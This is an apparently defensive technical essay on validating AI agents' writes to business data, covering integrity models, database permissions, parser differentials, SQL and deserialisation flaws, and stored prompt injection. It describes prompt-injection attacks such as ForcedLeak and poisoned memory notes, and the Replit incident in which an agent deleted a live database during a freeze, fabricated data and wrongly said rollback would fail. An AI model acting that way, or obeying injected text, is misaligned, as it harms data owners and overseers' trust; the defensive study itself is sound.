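Of these checks, only confirmation from a second source tests whether the account belongs to the supplier. Staff can ring the supplier on the number already on file. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer a service that compares the payee's name with the IBAN before a transfer. This exposes an account in a stranger's name, but it may miss one that an attacker has opened under a company name similar to the supplier's.

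The second source has to be independent of the first. If the agent can edit suppliers' phone numbers, an attacker can send one email to change the number and a later one to change the bank account, and the confirmation call will go to the attacker. The phone number therefore needs the same protection as the iban. The gate also has to receive the confirmation from the person or system that obtained it, because a note from the agent reading "confirmed by phone" doesn't prove that anyone called.

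OWASP recommends that other agents or an external source validate any memory that will persist across sessions. How much a second agent helps depends on what it reads. Two agents that rely on the same forged email will probably agree, and if they run on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

Staff have time to confirm changes to bank details by phone. If the company has 300 suppliers and each changes banks about once every five years, staff will make about 60 calls a year, which will take ten hours in total at ten minutes each. An agent may write hundreds of ordinary notes in a day, which is too many to confirm by phone.

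### How limits bound the damage

A rate limit restricts how many records an agent may change in an hour, and a batch limit restricts how many it may change in one call. Both stop a faulty loop that repeats the same write and slow down an attacker who needs many writes, but they do not stop a single carefully chosen change, because neither checks the record's content.

Their value lies in limiting the total loss. If h is the greatest harm one write can cause, r the greatest number of writes per hour, and T the number of hours until somebody detects the problem and stops it, then the loss L satisfies

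$$L \le h \times r \times T$$

Suppose the payment system pays at most 2,000 euros to a newly changed account before a person confirms it, the gate allows 20 changes an hour, and staff stop a bad run within six hours. The loss is then at most 2,000 × 20 × 6, or 240,000 euros.

The checks affect different terms of this product:

| Check | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Schema, checksum, foreign key | None, since an attacker can choose records that pass |
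| Range check, cap on payments to a new account | Lowers the harm per write |
| Compulsory confirmation from a second source | Removes the harm from changes that nobody confirms |
| Rate and batch limits | Lower the writes per hour |
| Alerts on unusual changes and rejected writes | Shorten the time to detection |

The checks in the first row still reduce the expected loss from honest errors, even though the worst case stays the same.

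The number of writes per hour is usually the easiest term to reduce. A company that expects 60 bank changes a year doesn't need to allow 20 an hour. With a limit of two a day, the loss in six hours would be at most 4,000 euros, or 8,000 if the six hours ran past midnight. Staff would rarely notice the limit, though somebody would have to lift it for a genuine bulk update.

The calculation fails if the agent can change one of its terms. The supplier record contains an amount_limit, and if the payment system relied on that field alone, a compromised agent could raise the limit in the same record that changed the account, increasing the harm per write. The 2,000-euro cap therefore has to be in a setting that the agent cannot edit. It must also apply to the total paid to the new account, not to each payment, because one changed iban redirects every later invoice from that supplier.

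How the gate counts writes can matter just as much. If it counts calls, and one call can import 500 records, then 20 calls an hour allow 10,000 changes, and the maximum loss rises to 120 million euros. Five agents with separate allowances of 20 records an hour can together cause a loss of 1.2 million euros. A counter that resets at the start of each clock hour also weakens the limit slightly, because a six-hour period can include parts of seven clock hours, which allows 140 changes and a loss of 280,000 euros. Counting the changes in the previous 60 minutes avoids this.

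Detection time is the hardest term to know in advance. If the company has no alerts and learns of the fraud only when an unpaid supplier complains after 30 days, the bound becomes 28.8 million euros, which is too high to be useful. The calculation must also include the time it takes to disable the agent and block the payments its changes would trigger. The formula does not cover all harm, because a single command can delete a whole table, and later agents can copy a poisoned note into new records after the original agent has stopped.

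### What would make a record trustworthy

In 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a model of how business systems can keep their data correct. Computer security had until then concentrated on military secrecy, and they argued that it had neglected integrity, which matters more to businesses. That October, 38 researchers, designers and security managers met to test the model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) gives the results and includes a summary of the rules by Donn Parker and Peter Neumann.

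The Clark–Wilson model divides data into constrained items, which the system trusts, and unconstrained items, which it does not. In the supplier example, the payment table is constrained and the incoming email is unconstrained. Only programs called transformation procedures may change constrained data. Other programs, called integrity verification procedures, check that the constrained data are in a valid state.

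The software enforces four of the nine rules. Users may change trusted data only through the procedures, and may run only the procedures they are authorised to use. The system must authenticate each user, and only a security officer may change the authorisations. Each permission links a user, a procedure and a set of data. The agent could therefore be allowed to run the procedure that edits a supplier's note but not the one that changes the bank account, even though both affect the same supplier.

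The remaining five rules require certification, meaning somebody examines the system and vouches for it. The trusted data must agree with the real world. Each procedure must leave the data in a valid state, as double-entry bookkeeping does by recording both sides of a transaction or neither. The system must log every operation and separate people's duties. In the report's example, four different people submit a purchase request, issue the order, receive the goods and authorise the payment, so none of them can complete a fraud alone.

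The last certification rule requires a procedure that accepts an unconstrained item (unverified input) to either turn it into a valid constrained item (trusted data) or reject it, whatever the input contains. For bank details, a suitable procedure would store the email's IBAN as a request and copy it into the payment table only after finance staff had confirmed it by phone.

A schema check alone does not meet this rule. It would accept record C and turn a stranger's account into trusted data, even though trusted data must agree with the real world. It also examines records one at a time, so it misses faults that appear only when records are compared, such as one bank account listed for 20 suppliers. The schema check is still a useful part of the procedure because it rejects input that the later steps could not handle safely.

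Even a well-designed procedure can fail, for instance if the attacker has taken over the supplier's telephone line. A separate group at the workshop, led by Wilson, covered how a system's data correspond to reality. A company can check this periodically by asking suppliers to confirm which payments they have received. That would reveal a diverted payment, though only after the money had gone.

A language model cannot serve as a transformation procedure, because nobody can certify what it will write for every possible email. Parker and Neumann contrast people with computer systems, which are programmed in advance and highly predictable. An agent is like a person in this respect, so its output should count as unconstrained data even when everything it read was trustworthy. The certified procedure should begin at the gate.

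The gate's code needs the same scrutiny. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, which reproduces guidance from OWASP, includes a sample program that should approve low-risk actions automatically and hold everything else for a person to review. The program stores the risk levels as words and compares them with a less-than-or-equal sign, which ranks them alphabetically: critical, high, low, medium. Because "critical" and "high" come before "low", the program as printed approves money transfers and database deletions without human review, but holds back an ordinary file edit. A tester would find the mistake by trying one action at each level.

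### Covering every route to the store

A certified procedure offers no protection if a program can bypass it and change the table directly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, sets out eight design principles for security. One is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, an online introduction to the paper, calls this the core of access control today. Another principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the fewest permissions the job requires.

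A company often has more routes to its supplier table than it realises. Besides the agent's official tool, there may be a bulk import, an administrator's web page, a maintenance script and a second agent with its own connection. A coding agent that can run shell commands may also find the database password in a configuration file and connect directly. The database can list every account with write permission on the table, which is a better guide to these routes than a diagram of the intended design.

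AWS identifies four routes into agent memory: what users type, what tools return, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which software summarises or merges older memories into new ones. Many developers check only the first. Consolidation is easy to overlook because no outsider takes part in it, yet a summary can repeat a false statement from any of its sources. AWS recommends running its content filter when an event first enters memory and again before consolidation.

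Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source program that applies the principle to memory. It sits between the agent and its memory store and checks every read and write using detectors and a written policy. Because it checks reads, it may catch a bad record that was stored before it was installed. But it can only check traffic that passes through it, so the agent must have no other connection to the store.

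One way to close other routes is to give the agent narrow write tools instead of raw SQL. A tool that runs any SQL command lets the model choose the table, the rows and the operation. A `set_note` tool that accepts a supplier_id and a text can change only one field in one row, because the tool's code contains the SQL statement and the model supplies only the two values. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper calls this arrangement a protected subsystem. Other programs can reach its data only by calling its procedures at designated entry points.

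The tool should also connect to the database through an account with few permissions, in case the tool itself has a fault. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the company could set these for the agent:

```sql
GRANT SELECT        ON supplier            TO supplier_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (note) ON supplier            TO supplier_agent;
GRANT INSERT        ON bank_change_request TO supplier_agent;
```

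The agent can now read the general supplier table, edit the notes in it and submit a request to change a bank account. It has no permission on `supplier_account`, which holds the payment details, so a command to change an iban fails even if an attacker persuades the agent to send one. The finance staff use a different database account to apply confirmed requests. The narrow tool is still needed, because with raw SQL and these same permissions the agent could overwrite every supplier's notes in one command.

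Each agent should have its own account. If several agents share one, nobody can tell from the log which agent made a change, or shut one out without stopping the others. An agent should not use an employee's account either. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who uses an assistant to corrupt customer records, with every change recorded under the name of the employee the assistant was helping.

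The agent also needs to be kept from changing the rules themselves. In PostgreSQL, the owner of a table can remove its constraints or delete the whole table, and an administrator can take away that right only by changing the owner. Developers often let a prototype agent use the account that created the tables, then forget to replace it. Similarly, an agent that can edit the gate's schema file, list of permissions or rate limits can approve its own writes.

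False bank details can influence a payment without entering the database. In another of OWASP's examples, hidden instructions lead a business assistant to show the attacker's bank details in place of a vendor's to an employee, who then makes the transfer by hand. A gate on the supplier table would not detect this. The company can close the route by requiring payments to use the iban in the table, not one copied from an assistant's answer.

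### The Replit incident

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the development platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent's instructions required human approval before proceeding. When Lemkin questioned it afterwards, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation.

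Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a public statement that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." He called this unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune, the company started automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause.

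The evidence for the invented records is less direct. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. OWASP's account mentions a fake database and false test results. *Data Quality Gates for Agentic Write Paths* gives a figure of 4,000 invented users, which appears in neither Fortune's report nor Masad's quoted statement. The OECD summary, which an AI system wrote, also calls the data loss permanent, but Fortune's report that Lemkin recovered the data himself is better supported.

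The deletion and the invented users call for different checks. The deletion was possible because an agent doing development work could write to production data. The freeze evidently left that permission in place, so it depended on the model following an instruction. Withdrawing the agent's write access during the freeze would have enforced it. Limiting how many records the agent could delete at once would also have helped, since no ordinary task requires an agent to delete over a thousand together.

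Permissions and batch limits would be less effective against invented users if adding users were part of the agent's job. A fictional person can have a well-formed name, a valid email address and an employer that exists in the company table, so the record would pass the schema, range and foreign-key checks. The gate would need to check the record against a second source, such as a sign-up log that the agent cannot write to, or a reply to a confirmation email.

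The agent also affected how quickly the harm could be limited, because it wrongly told Lemkin that rollback would not work in his case. Had he relied on that answer, he might have given up data he could still restore. Information about what an agent changed, and whether it can be reversed, should come from the database's own logs and backups.

### What OWASP and AWS recommend

OWASP and AWS both publish detailed guidance on these problems. OWASP is a non-profit organisation, and its advice does not depend on any product. *Agentic AI* lists 17 threats and groups the defences into six playbooks. Hundreds of experts contributed to a shorter list of the ten main risks for agents, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. AWS sells cloud services, and its guidance explains where in those services a developer should place each check.

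| | OWASP | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Before a memory write | Scan for anomalies, accept only trusted sources, check facts against them | Check the schema, filter the content, test whether it fits the current task |
| After a suspicious memory write | Check again and restore an earlier version | Block clear cases before storage and hold doubtful ones for a person |
| Before a tool write | Restrict and authenticate each function, limit its rate, require approval for financial, medical and administrative actions | Constrain the model, validate in the tool's code, apply business rules at a gateway |
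| Warning signs | Unusually frequent changes to memory or calls to a tool | A rise in the number of rejected writes |

AWS is more precise about tool writes. Every call to a tool passes through its gateway, a program that can enforce a rule such as a maximum amount without consulting a model. Because the rule is stored outside the tool's code, the finance department can review or change it without a new software release, and the rule is easier to keep out of the agent's reach. AWS warns against checking only user input while trusting the values that the model generates, which would leave the supplier agent's IBAN unchecked.

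AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* includes a five-level scale for companies to assess their own coverage. At the first level, any checks apply only to users' direct messages. At the second, the company has filters but covers memory writes and tool outputs inconsistently. At the third, it has listed every route into each agent and assigned a check to each route. These three levels concern which routes the checks cover, so a company could reach the third with filters that miss many attacks. At the fourth, it regularly tunes the filters on labelled examples from live use, and at the fifth, it uses the rates of missed attacks and false alarms as primary measures.

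OWASP gives more attention to whether stored information is true. It recommends recording the source of every memory update and comparing new knowledge with trusted sources before storing it long term. It calls this comparison "probabilistic truth-checking" but does not explain how to do it, or how certain the result should be before the system accepts a record. AWS's layer for facts in other systems could include such a comparison, but its guidance leaves the choice to the developer. Neither organisation specifies which fields need outside confirmation or reports how many bad writes its recommendations prevent.

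OWASP also recommends cryptographic validation for long-term memory, and Y-Security's sample code stores a checksum with each entry. These measures can reveal that somebody altered a record after the agent saved it. If the record was false when the agent wrote it, the checksum will still match, and a later reader may trust the content because of the match.

Both organisations want people to approve the most serious actions. OWASP warns that attackers can exploit this by sending reviewers so many requests that they approve them carelessly. It suggests automating low-risk decisions and limiting how often agents may ask for approval. For the supplier agent, that would mean checking notes automatically and sending the 60 or so bank changes a year to finance staff, who would then have time to ring each supplier.

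## When the validator and the reader interpret a record differently

The write gate reads a record once, and other programs read it again later, sometimes for years. The gate's approval protects those programs only if they interpret the bytes as the gate did. Otherwise the gate can check one IBAN while the payment system pays another, even though both programs work as intended. Testing each program separately won't reveal the fault, because it lies in how their interpretations differ.

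### Two parsers for one record

A parser turns JSON text into values a program can use. The JSON standard leaves some cases open, such as what a parser should do if an object contains the same field twice. Some parsers keep the first value, some keep the last, and others keep both or report an error.

Suppose an agent proposes a record for S00417 with two iban fields, the first holding a stranger's account and the second the supplier's real one. If the gate's parser keeps the last value, the gate checks the real account and approves the record. If the gate then stores the original text and the payment system's parser keeps the first value, the company pays the stranger. The schema doesn't prevent this, because a validator normally checks the parsed object, which no longer contains the duplicate.

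Until November 2017, CouchDB, an open-source database from the Apache Software Foundation, could read the same user record in two ways. As Max Justicz's *Remote Code Execution in CouchDB* (2017) explains, the database runs on Erlang, but its validation scripts use JavaScript. When somebody created or edited a user account, a script checked that they were not making themselves an administrator. If the record had two `roles` fields, the JavaScript parser kept only the last, while the Erlang parser kept both and the function that looked up a value returned the first. A user could therefore put the administrator role in the first field and leave the second empty, so that the script checked the empty list and the database used the other.

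Anyone who looked for the new administrator in CouchDB's web console could also be misled, because the console parsed accounts in JavaScript and showed the roles field as empty. An outsider cannot always tell from a service's interface which program will parse the data. Justicz first wrote that the main npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, was vulnerable too, and then corrected this. The registry accepted the same requests as CouchDB but had used its own login system since 2015.

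Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) rated the flaw critical and told all users to upgrade to version 1.7.1 or 2.1.1. In those versions, the Erlang parser keeps the last of any duplicate fields, as JavaScript does. This removed one difference, but parsers can differ in other ways. JavaScript rounds whole numbers above about nine quadrillion, which can change the last digits of a long identifier. Go's standard JSON library ignores case when matching field names, so it can treat `IBAN` and `iban` as the same field.

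Justicz advises against using more than one parser on the same data. A gate can follow this advice by parsing the incoming text once, rejecting duplicate fields, checking the resulting object and generating new text from it. The gate stores only the new text, which has a single iban, the one it checked. Saving each value in its own database column works equally well, but many systems keep agent memories as JSON text in one column. The gate can log the original for investigators, provided that no program acts on it.

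Re-serialising, as programmers call this, can change the spacing or the order of the fields. That would invalidate a digital signature on the original text, so the gate has to verify any signature before re-serialising. Later readers can still misread a large number, so long identifiers should be stored as text. A tester can check the gate by sending it a record in which one field appears twice, with a different harmless value each time, and confirming that the gate refuses it.

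### Changes between the check and the store

Software often normalises data, converting different ways of writing a value into one standard form, which causes trouble if it happens after the check. For example, banks print IBANs with spaces, which a payment system may remove before it pays. If the schema allowed spaces, the `UNIQUE` constraint on the supplier table would treat the spaced and unspaced versions of one IBAN as different values, so an attacker could list the same account for several suppliers. As with type coercion, the gate should normalise the record before checking it.

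Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, creates the same problem with letters. It includes several versions of many letters, such as the wide forms used alongside Chinese and Japanese text. A filter may miss a forbidden word written in wide letters, and a later program may then convert the word to ordinary letters.

Truncation can reverse the meaning of a record. Suppose a note says "Pay the new account only after finance has confirmed it by phone". If a program cuts the note after the first four words, it becomes an unconditional instruction to pay. Older versions of the database MySQL shortened text that was too long for its column and by default gave only a warning. Agent software also shortens long notes to fit them into a model's context. Conversely, a validator may read only the beginning of a record that the agent later loads in full. The schema's length limit should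 therefore be no higher than the lowest limit among the programs that read the field, and the validator should reject longer text instead of cutting it.

A record may also change while it waits for storage. For example, finance staff might approve a change to bank details at 10:00, the agent might edit the request at 10:01, and another program might apply it at 10:05. The company would then store a change that nobody approved. The database permissions in the previous section prevent this by letting the agent add a request but not edit one. Where that is impractical, the approval can include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact content. The program that applies the change recalculates the hash and refuses the request if the hashes differ. If a record contains a web address, the gate should save a copy of the page it checked, because the owner can change the live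 page at any time.

Security engineers call this gap time-of-check to time-of-use. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They reviewed the tasks by hand and judged that 56 required an agent to read something and later act as if it had not changed. They counted opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks, but the result suggests that the pattern is common in ordinary work.

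The most effective remedy tested combined two tool calls into one, so that the model did no reasoning between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A shorter gap makes an attack harder to time, but only a lock or a database transaction prevents another program from changing the data in between. Rewriting the user's request only reduced risky plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 14% of the risky sequences that the agent planned. The reported fall in vulnerable runs from 12% to 8% probably counts only those that the monitor detected, since the manual check found far more.

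*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on this problem in agents. One was the study by Lilienthal and Hong. The other showed, in ten open-source browser agents, that a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

### Data that a program runs or rebuilds

Some programs can execute stored text as well as read it. A database executes SQL commands, which are text, and a badly written tool builds each command by pasting values into it. SQL uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so a supplier name like O'Neill would be cut off after the O. If an honest agent wrote the name, the command would usually fail with an error. An attacker can choose the rest of the value so that the database executes it as part of the command. This is called SQL injection.

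A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the values separately:

```sql
UPDATE supplier SET note = ? WHERE supplier_id = ?
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database treats whatever the note contains as a value, never as part of the command. Placeholders cannot stand for table or column names, so a tool that needs to vary those should choose them from a fixed list.

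Anthropic's reference SQLite server for the Model Context Protocol, an example program that connects agents to a database, lacked this protection. According to *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, by the security company Trend Micro, developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and out of scope, and it planned no patch. The code had always carried a notice that it was not for production use, so anyone who used a copy has to repair it.

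Trend Micro's suggested fix accepts the values separately and rejects text that contains more than one command. But it still takes the SQL command itself from the tool call, so a compromised agent could supply a harmful command without injection. A narrow tool like `set_note` also prevents this.

A restriction in the server's code can also fail when the database's own permissions would still work. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes SQL injection in Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, which was supposed to be read-only. The researchers bypassed that restriction and ran other commands. A database account without write permission would have prevented any changes. Anthropic withdrew the server in July 2025, but developers were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week in August. A separately maintained copy contains a fix.

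Some programs serialise objects, turning them into text they can save or send, and later deserialise that text to rebuild the objects. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, marks its own serialised objects with a reserved key. When it loads saved text, it constructs an object wherever it finds the key and treats the rest as plain data.

The security firm Cyata (2025) found that LangChain's serialising functions did not escape plain data containing the key that LangChain reserves for marking its own objects. An attacker could use prompt injection to make a model include the key in its output. LangChain would save that output as data and later load it as one of its own objects. The affected fields held extra details about a model's response and had no fixed structure, so no schema excluded the key. Cyata listed 12 vulnerable routes, including logs, message histories and caches.

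Loading such an object could reveal passwords and access keys from the server's settings, because LangChain allowed this by default. It could also trigger network requests, since some of the permitted object types send one when constructed. Cyata suspected that an attacker might be able to run code directly but did not find a way. The missing escape went unnoticed for two and a half years. Yarden Porat, who found it, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the flaw was in the code that saved the data, not the code that loaded it. A developer who examined only the loading code could easily have missed it.

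LangChain fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 (US National Vulnerability Database [NVD], 2025). According to its documentation, LangChain now wraps any plain data containing the reserved key in an escape marker and removes the marker on loading. LangChain also shortened the default list of objects it will construct, stopped loading secrets by default and blocked a type of template that can run code, according to the advisory published by OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

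More problems followed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reports that some older parts of LangChain still allowed every object type on its trusted list. Fluid Attacks' vulnerability database credits researchers with finding a way around a marker check when LangChain saved and reloaded data. An escaping scheme has to work everywhere data is saved or loaded, and a framework this large has many such places.

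A safer reader never lets stored data determine which object it constructs. The payment system can expect a supplier record, read the four named fields as text and numbers, and ignore or reject anything else. LangChain's documentation warns developers not to use *load* on untrusted input and to treat serialised objects as executable configuration. By that standard, *load* is unsuitable for reading an agent's saved output.

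A single stored value may need different protection for each program that reads it:

| Reader | How it could misread the text | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| SQL database | As part of a command | Parameterised query |
| Web page | As page code or a script | HTML encoding when the page displays it |
| Spreadsheet | As a formula | Export the cell as text |
| Object loader | As an object to construct | Read fixed fields as plain values |
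| Language model | As an instruction or a trusted field | No reliable encoding |

The company should store the original value and encode it only when passing it to a particular reader. If the gate stored O'Neill with its apostrophe encoded for HTML, the web page would display the name correctly, but the payment system would send the HTML code to the bank as part of the supplier's name.

### Text that a language model reads

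Trend Micro's analysis shows how an ordinary database flaw can lead to stored prompt injection. In its example, customers submit support tickets through a web form, and the system screens tickets marked "pending" before an agent handles those marked "open". An attacker uses SQL injection to create an extra ticket that is already open and contains instructions. The agent later reads the ticket and emails customer data to the attacker. Trend Micro demonstrated this attack but does not report that anyone has carried it out against a real target.

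A parameterised query would have kept the attacker's text inside the original ticket, which would still have been pending, so the screening step would have examined it. But if the screening had missed the instructions, the agent would have received them anyway, because a parameterised query only controls how the database interprets text.

ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, required no database flaw. Noma Security first asked the agent general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce, and it answered them. Noma then went through the fields of the public enquiry form and found Description the most suitable for carrying instructions, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the field held up to 42,000 characters,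 210 times the limit on the supplier note.

The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce fixed it by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have used. These measures block the route by which the data left but do not stop an agent from following instructions in an enquiry, so an attacker might still make it do something else.

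Salesforce's *Security Advisories* shows that the company had already begun to limit what a misled agent could do, though it does not list ForcedLeak by name. In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring a person's confirmation for several standard actions, including updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password, citing prompt injection as the reason.

Escaping works for SQL and HTML because only certain characters can change how a parser reads the text. The parser applies the same rules every time, so a developer can make those characters harmless. An instruction to a language model needs no special characters. The agent has to understand a customer's enquiry, and text it can understand can also influence it. An encoding that stopped the model from understanding an instruction would also stop it from understanding the enquiry.

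Models do not reliably respect escaping, even when the text only imitates the structure of a record. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested whether text inside one field could pass for a separate, trusted field. For example, part of an email's body might look to a model like a second email from a colleague. The tool had escaped the quotation marks correctly, so an ordinary parser would have read a single email, but the attack still misled six models from late 2025 in 31% to 43% of the JSON tests. Substituting other punctuation for the JSON characters worked about as well on GPT-5.2, so escaping only those characters would not have helped.

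Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. It also damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths, and the models' accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

Choi and colleagues had better results when they added a random suffix to each real field name and told the model to trust only names with that suffix. On JSON, this also kept the success rate at 3% or less. Accuracy fell only slightly for the OpenAI and Google models, but by five to seven percentage points for the two Claude models. The suffix helps a model identify where a field begins and ends, but the model can still follow an instruction in the note even if it correctly identifies the text as part of the note.

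Human approval may not catch the error either. Choi and colleagues deceived three coding agents that asked the user for permission before running a command or accepting a code change. The explanation with each request repeated the agent's misreading, so the action looked safe. CouchDB's console had a similar weakness because it displayed the validator's version of the account instead of the one the database used. A person who approves a bank change should see the stored fields and the original email, not just the agent's summary.

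### Limiting the free text an agent reads

If no encoding makes text safe for a model, a company can reduce how much text reaches its agents, most easily by shortening fields. Cutting the enquiry form from 42,000 characters to 500 would leave less room for a long series of instructions or a fake record. A single instruction would still fit, as it did in the supplier note, and an attacker could spread a longer one over several records that the agent loads together. Customers with complicated problems would probably send attachments instead, which are harder to check.

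Enumerations, such as the fixed list suggested earlier for the note, are much more restrictive. Even an attacker with full control of the agent that writes the field can only choose a false value from the list, which might make the next agent expect an invoice in the wrong month. But a fixed list can't describe cases that the developer did not foresee. An "other" option can send these to a person, though a text box beside it would let an attacker write free text again.

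Fields such as company names, street addresses, email subjects and file names have to remain text because they vary too much for a fixed list. Outsiders often choose their values, and developers easily overlook these fields because they look like labels. A pattern can at least limit their length and exclude line breaks.

A company can also withhold free text from the agents that have the most power. The agent that prepares invoices for payment needs the account and the limit but can usually manage without the notes. In PostgreSQL, its permissions could consist of this line:

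```sql
GRANT SELECT (supplier_id, iban, amount_limit) ON supplier_account TO invoice_agent;
```

Without access to the `supplier` table, the agent cannot load a note, even if somebody asks it to. It also misses useful information, such as a supplier's agreement to delay an invoice, and a member of staff then has to deal with the exception.

When a task does depend on free text, a separate model with no tools can read it and fill in fixed fields for the more powerful agent, which researchers call a dual-LLM design. This requires an extra model call and loses any detail that has no field. The design keeps the powerful agent from reading the attacker's instructions, but as Choi and colleagues point out, the values it receives may still be the attacker's. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for controlling how information moves through an agent, gives the example of a transfer in which the agent follows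 the steps the user wanted but sends the money to an account the attacker chose. Record C would pass through this design unchanged, so the company would still need to phone the supplier.

The choice of fields is useful only if it matches what the agents load. To check this, a tester can write a different harmless code word into each text field of a test copy, run the agents on ordinary tasks and search the logged model inputs for the code words. If a code word from the public enquiry form appears in the input of an agent that can send email or start payments, the company should either keep the form's text out of that agent's input or remove the agent's permission to take those actions.

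## How poisoned data acts after the session ends

Ending a session clears the model's working context, including any malicious email or web page it has read, but does not reverse what the agent did. Changed rows, saved notes and sent emails remain until somebody removes them. Restarting a compromised agent gives it a clean context, but it may then reload the attacker's words from its own records.

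Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, express this with a formula for the context a model receives at each step:

$$C = \mathcal{A}(I, H, p, q)$$

Here I is the developer's instructions, H is the history of the current session, p is whatever the software has loaded from the persistent stores, and q is the current request. The function A combines them into one context. Ending the session clears H, but the next session loads a new p from the same stores. In the supplier example, the forged email was part of H, so it is gone. But the note "bank details confirmed by phone" is in the supplier record, so it is part of p whenever an agent loads that record.

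The later session is also less likely to detect the fraud, because it doesn't have the sender's address or the wording of the request, which were visible in the original email. It has only a one-line note in the company's own database, in the same format as every legitimate note.

### Four stages from email to action

Xie and colleagues divide a stored attack into four stages: injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. An attack can fail at any of them, and the last column gives the most common reason for failure in their tests.

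| Stage | In the supplier example | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | An agent reads a forged email | (not measured) |
| Persistence | The agent saves a note based on the email | The model refused to write it (71.3% of failures) |
| Incorporation | A later session loads the note | The agent never searched the store (79.4%) |
| Activation | The second agent skips its own confirmation because of the note | The model kept to its existing criteria (52.7%) |

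The attacker acts only in the first stage, through an ordinary channel such as email. He does not need access to the store or need to know what anyone will later ask the agent.

Xie and colleagues compare this to stored cross-site scripting, a long-established attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment containing a script, the site saves it, and the browser of everyone who later opens the page runs the script. HTML encoding prevents this, but it has no reliable equivalent for language models. An instruction to a model can also survive a summary or a paraphrase, whereas one missing character can break a script. The model is safer than the browser in one respect, because it may read a poisoned note and ignore it, while a browser runs any valid script.

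### How often an attack completes every stage

To measure the stages, Xie and colleagues built a benchmark of 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. Their agent had a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools. In the first session, it received the attacker's request and could write to one chosen store. The researchers then discarded everything except the stored state and gave the agent an ordinary request in a new session. They tested five models and ran every case three times.

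On average, the agents wrote the poisoned content in 77.4% of attempts. Later sessions loaded 86.3% of what the agents had written, and 64.6% of the loaded content had the effect the attacker wanted. Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded from end to end. Across the three areas, 53% to 74% of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded from end to end, compared with 8% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

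Multiplying the three average rates gives a slightly different total:

$$0.774 \times 0.863 \times 0.646 \approx 0.43$$

For a single group of attempts the multiplication is exact, because each stage starts with the attempts that survived the previous one. It is only approximate for averages over several models, because a model that does badly at one stage may do well at another. Two of the models in the shopping cases show how large the difference can be:

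| Model | Written | Incorporated | Activated | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Average of the two | 66.7% | 83.9% | 69.8% | 31.5% |

The three averages in the bottom row multiply to 39%, well above the true average of 31.5%, because they combine Llama's strong tendency to write with GLM's strong tendency to act, and neither model has both. Across all five models and three areas, these differences partly cancel out, so the product, 43%, is close to the measured 41.9%.

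The separate rates are more useful to a defender than the total. GLM-5.1 refused most writes, but in the shopping cases it acted on every poisoned record that a later session loaded. A company using it would gain most by keeping the remaining poisoned records out of the agent's context. Llama wrote almost anything but often failed to act on it. This may reflect limited ability more than caution, and if so, switching to a stronger model could increase the risk.

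### Stores loaded every time and stores searched on demand

Whether a poisoned record reaches a later session depends largely on where it is stored. Some software loads a store, such as a file of standing instructions or a short user profile, into every session. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the later session always incorporated poisoned content from these stores. Other stores hold more than fits in a context, so the agent has to search them. For these, the incorporation rate averaged about 50%, because the agent might not run a search, or the search might return other records.

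Suppose the company keeps a one-page file of payment rules that every agent loads, and thousands of notes that agents search by topic. A false sentence in the payment rules affects every later session, including those that deal with other suppliers. The same sentence in a note affects only the sessions in which an agent's search returns that note. The company should therefore limit write access to the payment rules much more strictly than access to the notes, and an agent that reads outside email should not be able to change the rules at all.

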